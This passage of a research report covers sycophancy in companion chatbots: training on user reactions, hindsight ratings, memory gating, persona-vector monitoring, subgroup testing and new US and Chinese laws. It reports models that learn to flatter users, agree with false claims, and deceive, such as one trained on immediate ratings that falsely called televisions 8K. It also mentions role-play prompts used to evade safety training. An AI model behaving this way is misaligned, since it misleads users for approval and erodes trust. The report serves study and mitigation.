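Another option is to use reactions to select training data rather than as a direct reward. Nie and colleagues made annotators' choices the main reward for Meta's characters because they could control the quality of those choices, while user signals stayed noisy even after extensive filtering. They call the use of such signals in reinforcement learning an open research question. They also trained a second kind of preference model, which compares two replies side by side, and used both models to evaluate new versions. A reply that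 scores well by exploiting a quirk in one model may not score well on the other, although both learned from annotators and would reproduce any preference for flattery those annotators had. This arrangement gives users less say than annotators, even though users are the ones who keep talking to the character. A style can also still enter the model through the conversations it trains on, as the spread of emojis suggested.

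A stricter version uses reactions only to choose which conversations to review and leaves judging the replies to a separate grader or reviewer. OpenAI, for example, collects conversations in which users flagged factual errors and has a separate grader check the new replies. A companion app could likewise send conversations with many rerolls to reviewers, who would decide whether the replies were dull, wrong or not flirtatious enough.

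Rebalancing ratings by type of claim is difficult, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who recommend it, haven't trained a model on rebalanced data. Suppose a developer gave invalid moral claims more weight because they were rare in Chatbot Arena. Voters there favored the more agreeable reply to such claims by 23.4 points, so the change would teach the model more flattery. The same change would help in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. Before increasing a category's weight, the developer has to check what raters rewarded, and discard or re-rate the comparisons in which they rewarded agreement with a false claim. The company's grader would then decide which moral claims are invalid, and some users will reasonably dispute its decisions.

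Rewriting an AI judge's instructions had less effect. In the same researchers' rubric experiment, a neutral judge led to inappropriate agreement in 37.9% of replies, and the rubrics that opposed values like supportiveness lowered this only to 36.9%.

Some people vote for bad replies on purpose. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial and non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) found that filters worked best when they judged a user's behavior across many examples instead of each example alone. Such a filter can catch someone who upvotes every insult, but it can also exclude people with unusual, harmless tastes, such as very blunt humor. It won't catch sincere users who enjoy being told they are right, because their votes look normal.

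### Ratings given after the consequences

A rating given at the end of a conversation depends on what the user expects to happen next, and the chatbot has just influenced that expectation. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed showing raters the likely outcome before asking for their judgment. They distinguish two ways of valuing a conversation:

foresight value = expected benefit, given what the user believes after the conversation

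hindsight value = expected benefit, given a model of the world that hasn't seen the chatbot's reply

A chatbot can raise the foresight value by making the user too optimistic, but it can raise the hindsight value only by leading the user to a better decision. The world model may contain errors, but the chatbot's reply can't change them, so training doesn't reward attempts to do so.

In the main test, a chatbot advised simulated shoppers on three products. Only the chatbot could see each product's features. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Otherwise the score was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid, so a shopper who paid $800 when a suitable product cost $600 scored 0.75.

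When Liang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the real score fell below zero, meaning that shoppers would, on average, have done better to buy nothing. When the simulated raters saw the outcome before rating, satisfaction and the real score rose together. In one case, a shopper wanted an 8K television, but none of the three available was 8K. The model trained on immediate ratings said that two of them were, while the model trained with hindsight said that none were.

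The pattern held for restaurant and course recommendations. In an online study, people made better choices with the hindsight-trained model and were more satisfied with it. Although that model had trained only on shopping, it did better on general tests of truthfulness and sycophancy. This is the most direct evidence that a different kind of rating can reduce deception without making users less satisfied.

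However, the models are small and old, and a television's resolution is easy to check. A world model would need information about a user's sister to simulate what happens after he confronts her. If its simulated confrontations usually ended well, the chatbot would learn the same optimism.

A company could instead ask real users a week later whether the advice had helped. This would interrupt people, and those who had left the app wouldn't answer. Later ratings also miss mistakes that users never discover. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, most of the Claude users who had acted on a false belief went on believing it, so many would presumably still have given a high rating a week later. And if months of conversation have changed what someone wants, even a well-informed rating may reflect the chatbot's influence.

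### Adapting to one user within bounds

*Bounded personalization* lets a user's feedback change how a chatbot speaks but not what it treats as true or which boundaries it keeps. A user could teach it to be brief, playful or affectionate, and it would still tell them not to skip their medicine. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, whether a reply sounded friendly or machinelike had no reliable effect on how far it swayed participants, which gives some reason to think a chatbot can adapt its style to users while keeping its facts and boundaries fixed.

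Changing a model's tone can also change its judgment. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to sound warmer, the models made more errors, particularly when the user was sad or mistaken. One possible safeguard is to have the model write an answer without the user's profile, rewrite it in the user's preferred style, then check that the rewrite keeps every correction. This takes more time and computing, and the check might miss a "no" that has softened into "it's usually best not to".

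*Memory gating* withholds stored information when it could distort the answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest excluding a profile, or summarizing it differently, when a question calls for factual correction or disagreement, but they did not test this. In their experiment, a matching profile added 6.97 points of unwarranted agreement. If a gate withheld the profile for 80% of the questions that needed correction, and the profile kept its full effect on the rest, the average increase would fall to about 1.4 points. The gate would not reduce the effect of personal conversation, which raised agreement by about two points without any profile.

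The hard cases are questions where the chatbot needs the user's profile and also has to correct the user. When someone asks whether to double a dose, the chatbot should consider their other medicines but ignore their preference for reassurance. Blocking the whole profile would make the answer less safe. It would be better to sort the stored notes beforehand, keeping facts such as allergies and withholding opinions and personality traits.

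Hu and colleagues tested five methods of filtering stored memories across four memory systems and two models. Some had the model judge whether each memory was relevant, and others condensed the memories into a summary. The most effective methods raised scores on the over-personalization test by up to 20%, but they often made the model worse at recalling and using information about the user, by up to 8.5%. The methods that preserved this ability raised scores by at most 6.7%. GPT-4o-mini scored 83.1 without memory and 56.0 with the simplest memory system, so even a 20% improvement would raise the lower score only to about 67.

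Filtering by relevance can let through memories that are closely related to a question but make the answer worse. The systems retrieved such memories for test questions that resembled a user's interests but weren't about the user.

A user who selects "playful" or "friends only" in a settings menu has said what he wants, whereas a system that infers it from rerolls may be wrong. But he has to know his preferences in advance and find the menu. Settings also fail if the model doesn't follow them, as happened to the Replika user who chose "brother", so a company has to test whether each setting still holds after hours of conversation.

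Visible memory lets users correct or delete a wrong note and check what the chatbot claims to remember. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about things the user had never told it. Its score for resisting the false memory fell from 68 without a memory system to between 22 and 27 with one. But the notes can't show what a model infers afresh from old conversations. Users need a reset button to clear those inferences and any personal weights, though it also removes adaptations they want.

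Sexual content justifies a stricter rule, because a wrong guess can amount to harassment. An explicit opt-in would keep it off until an adult turned it on, even if that adult had kept many flirtatious replies. The choice should be easy to reverse and could cover only certain characters or conversations. One drawback is that the company then stores a record of the user's sexual preferences, which could leak.

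An opt-in doesn't protect other users if everyone's reactions still train the same model. The company could exclude opted-in conversations from the shared training data, or include the setting in the model's training text. Williams and colleagues found that a model can learn to treat people differently based on a cue as trivial as their favorite color. A deliberate setting could be a much better cue, and the model could learn that romance is welcome only when the setting is on. Nobody appears to have published a test of this in a companion app.

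An opt-in for adults also depends on knowing who is an adult. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) describes how California's newest chatbot law handles this. For apps, the phone's operating system and app store will pass on the user's age bracket. For chatbots in a web browser, proposed state rules would allow methods such as facial age estimation and government identification, but not a user's own statement of their age. Adults lose some privacy under these methods, and a child using a parent's phone could still pass as an adult.

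### Keeping a persona steady in long conversations

Developers can also monitor a model's internal activity for drift. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues instructed models to show a trait, such as sycophancy, while answering questions, and also instructed them to avoid it. The difference in average internal activity between the two cases gives a direction called a persona vector. Developers can measure how far a model has moved in that direction during a conversation, often before it writes the next reply.

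The same tool works on pooled training. Chen and colleagues used it to flag training examples likely to make a model more sycophantic. They also reduced the shift by adding the vector during training, so that training changed the model itself less in that direction. They tested the method on two small models, and someone has to name the trait in advance.

Lu and colleagues limited a model's activity along a direction they call the assistant axis. When the activity moved outside its normal range, they pushed it back to the edge of that range. This roughly halved harmful replies to prompts that used role-play to get around safety training, with little effect on ability test scores.

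Users of companion apps often want a character other than the default assistant. A limit that keeps a coding helper professional would spoil a vampire character. The app could instead record the character's own activity at the start and restrict movement away from that, but this is untested. A monitor based on the default persona would also miss a default that is itself too flattering, as GPT-4o's was in April 2025.

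Reminding the model of its role takes less effort, and it mostly worked in the long coding sessions that Ding and colleagues studied. The reminders in recent laws address the user instead. Telling someone to take a break may end an escalating conversation, but if the person keeps going, the model still continues from the same text.

### Testing by user group before release

The tests that companies or researchers ran missed several failures because they measured averages. Williams and colleagues found that adding safety data can improve the scores on such tests without protecting vulnerable users.

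In the escalation example, the model's behavior changed for only 2% of users, so the overall rate of escalating replies rose only from 5% to 6.4%. If a developer runs 1,000 simulated conversations with the old model and 1,000 with the new one, a difference of 1.4 points could easily arise by chance. Among the affected users, however, the rate rose to 75%. If the developer simulates just 50 conversations with users from that group on each model, the old model will escalate in two or three and the new one in about 37. Testing each group separately therefore makes the change much easier to detect, with fewer conversations.

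An average can hide large differences between users even without targeting. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the rate of inappropriate agreement before any personalization was 14.0% with users who seemed open to disagreement and 34.2% with users who seemed closed to it. The average across all their test messages was about 22%, which is far from the rate for either group.

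Choosing which groups to test is difficult. A developer can start with age, signs of distress, heavy use and a history of upvoting praise, but the model may have learned a cue that isn't on the list. To search for such cues, the developer can send the same message with hundreds of different stored profiles and look for those that change the reply most. If the developer then compares 100 groups and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, about five will look worse even if nothing has changed, so the test has to be repeated on new conversations before the developer acts on the results.

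To test for escalation, developers also need simulated users who stay for weeks. Each would have a consistent taste, vote and reroll accordingly, and return with the app's memory turned on. After every few sessions, the developer would ask the chatbot the same set of questions, including some where it should disagree. Simulated users are less varied than real ones, and when simulated and live tests give different results, as they did for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it can be hard to tell which to believe.

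A test protects users only if a bad result can stop a release. OpenAI promised to block launches over personality problems and said that indirect measurements or staff members' impressions could be enough to do so. It also admitted that it hadn't announced the April update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. A company that reserves its full tests for major releases would miss the next update of that kind.

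### What the laws cover

Most new laws on companion chatbots deal mainly with disclosure and suicide prevention. Fewer provisions concern engagement, and hardly any concern training on users' reactions. In *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) count twelve US states with companion chatbot laws. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were in force by September 2026.

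| Law | Status in December 2026 | Rules on engagement | Rules on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Break reminder every three hours for known minors | None |
| California, SB 1119 | Signed; main duties start July 2027 | For children: time limits, memory and notifications off by default, measures against flattery and romance | Limits on reusing children's data, without naming training |
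| New York | In force | None beyond disclosure and crisis protocols | None |
| China | In force since July 2026 | No service may aim to create dependence; reminders after two hours | Users control their data; a draft required separate consent for training |

A draft of California's SB 243 went further, according to a July 2025 California Assembly committee analysis. It would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use or rewarding users at unpredictable intervals. The law as passed has no such clause and instead requires the three-hour reminder when a company knows that the user is a minor.

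SB 1119, which Governor Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, addresses the causes of persona drift much more directly. It is named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died in 2025. By default, the law turns off conversational memory and push notifications for children and limits their use to one hour per session and two hours a day (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026). Only a parent can change these defaults. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from showing romantic interest in a child, discouraging breaks or using flattery "disproportionate to the context".

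The memory rule allows some personalization because it doesn't count stored preferences as conversational memory, so a child could still ask for short answers or a particular language. The law also requires companies to have safeguards that keep memory from weakening a chatbot's other protections before they can provide memory by default to users aged 16 and over.

The flattery rule covers only some sycophancy. An April 2026 California Assembly analysis of a children's chatbot bill defined "sycophantic" as validating a user's preferences or desires with the main purpose or effect of optimizing engagement. SB 1119 as signed drops this definition and refers to excessive praise, which an auditor can judge from the reply without determining the company's motives. But the rule might not cover a chatbot that tells a teenager his friends are entirely to blame for a quarrel, because the reply may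 contain no praise.

It is also unclear whether a company may train a shared model on children's votes. The law lets it use a child's personal information only for purposes such as providing or maintaining a service the child requested, ensuring safety and complying with the law. A company could argue that retraining maintains the service, but a regulator could answer that the child requested a conversation, not improvements to future models.

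Other gaps concern timing and scope. SB 1119 removes SB 243's special rules for minors, apparently from January 1, 2027, but most of the replacements don't apply until July 1. Companies must assess the risks of a "substantial modification", a term that might not cover an update the company considers subtle. Independent audits begin by 2029, but companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, and these may include the makers of some apps built entirely around companionship.

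Penalties reach $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. *A Victory for Children*, a California Senate press release, also emphasizes families' right to sue. But the law requires families to prove actual harm, which may be hard when a chatbot's manner changes gradually.

China's rules apply to adults as well. Five government bodies issued them in April 2026 (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). Besides banning dependence as a goal, they prohibit content that caters excessively to users or damages their real relationships, according to the Hong Kong China News Agency (2026). Of these laws, this prohibition comes closest to a general ban on sycophancy, though its scope largely depends on what regulators consider excessive. The law firm Latham & Watkins thinks the rules are unlikely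 to apply to companies that serve Chinese users from abroad.

Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* explains that the draft would generally have required companies to get separate consent before training on users' conversations, whereas nearly all Chinese consumer products used them by default and let people opt out. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that the final rules give users full control over their personal data, which is too general to show whether the consent requirement survived. A consent rule would let people keep their conversations out of pooled training, but users who consented would still shape the model that everyone gets, and they may be the most enthusiastic users.

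The most relevant US inquiry comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Character.AI's developer, to explain how their companion chatbots make money from engagement and how they use what people tell them. If the FTC publishes the answers, they could show which reactions enter training. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported a broader investigation in September 2026, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported formal demands the following month, but neither action is specific to companion chatbots.

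The best-known enforcement against companion apps has relied on laws other than companion chatbot laws. Italy fined Luka under privacy law, and Kentucky sued Character.AI though it isn't one of the twelve states with such a law.

### Paternalism and informed choice

Adults could fairly object to much of this. People choose melodramatic novels and indulgent friends, and a company or government that forbids an intense companion chatbot is deciding for them what a good relationship looks like. Some ChatGPT users made a similar case in posts collected by Noshin and colleagues. One, writing as a mental health professional, defended ChatGPT's affirming manner, and another argued that validation had clearly improved someone's mental health and life.

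Limits can also take away something people depend on, and a lonely person who loses a flattering companion may not find a more candid one. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew user-created companions before the new rules took effect. Like Replika's sudden removal of erotic role-play, this affected people who had done nothing wrong. *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void* (Zhang, 2026) argues that policymakers should look for ways to support people who seek social comfort, instead of dealing only with the misuse of AI.

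The usual reply is that people should be free to choose such a companion as long as they know what they are choosing. That principle supports many of the measures above, because an adult whose rerolls trained a profile he has never seen hasn't made the kind of choice he makes by turning on romance. It is also why pooled training needs tighter limits than personal settings, since nobody can consent for the model's other users.

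But users who know about flattery may still not notice it. *Invisible Saboteurs (2025)* had novices solve problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. Most couldn't describe any difference between them and rated both highly. One participant said that people absorbed in a task follow the same path and "don't notice". The researchers hadn't told participants whether the chatbots differed, so clear labels might have helped.

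Even a warning might not protect everyone. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* also simulates a user who suspects that the chatbot is sycophantic and discounts its answers. The suspicion helps on average, and the user quickly recognizes a chatbot that flatters too much. In some runs, however, the user still becomes convinced of something false. If real people respond similarly, subtle flattery could be more dangerous than obvious flattery to users who know about sycophancy.

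Informed choice therefore requires more than a notice on the first screen. A companion app could let users compare a flattering and a candid answer to the same personal question before they pick a default, then offer the choice again after a few months. Users could also choose, in a calm moment, which subjects the character should always discuss candidly, such as medicine, money or whether to cut off a relative. An otherwise adoring companion could then still tell a user that his business plan won't work. If an adult has seen the difference and wants adoration on that subject too, the case for overruling him is weak unless the replies put him or someone else in danger.
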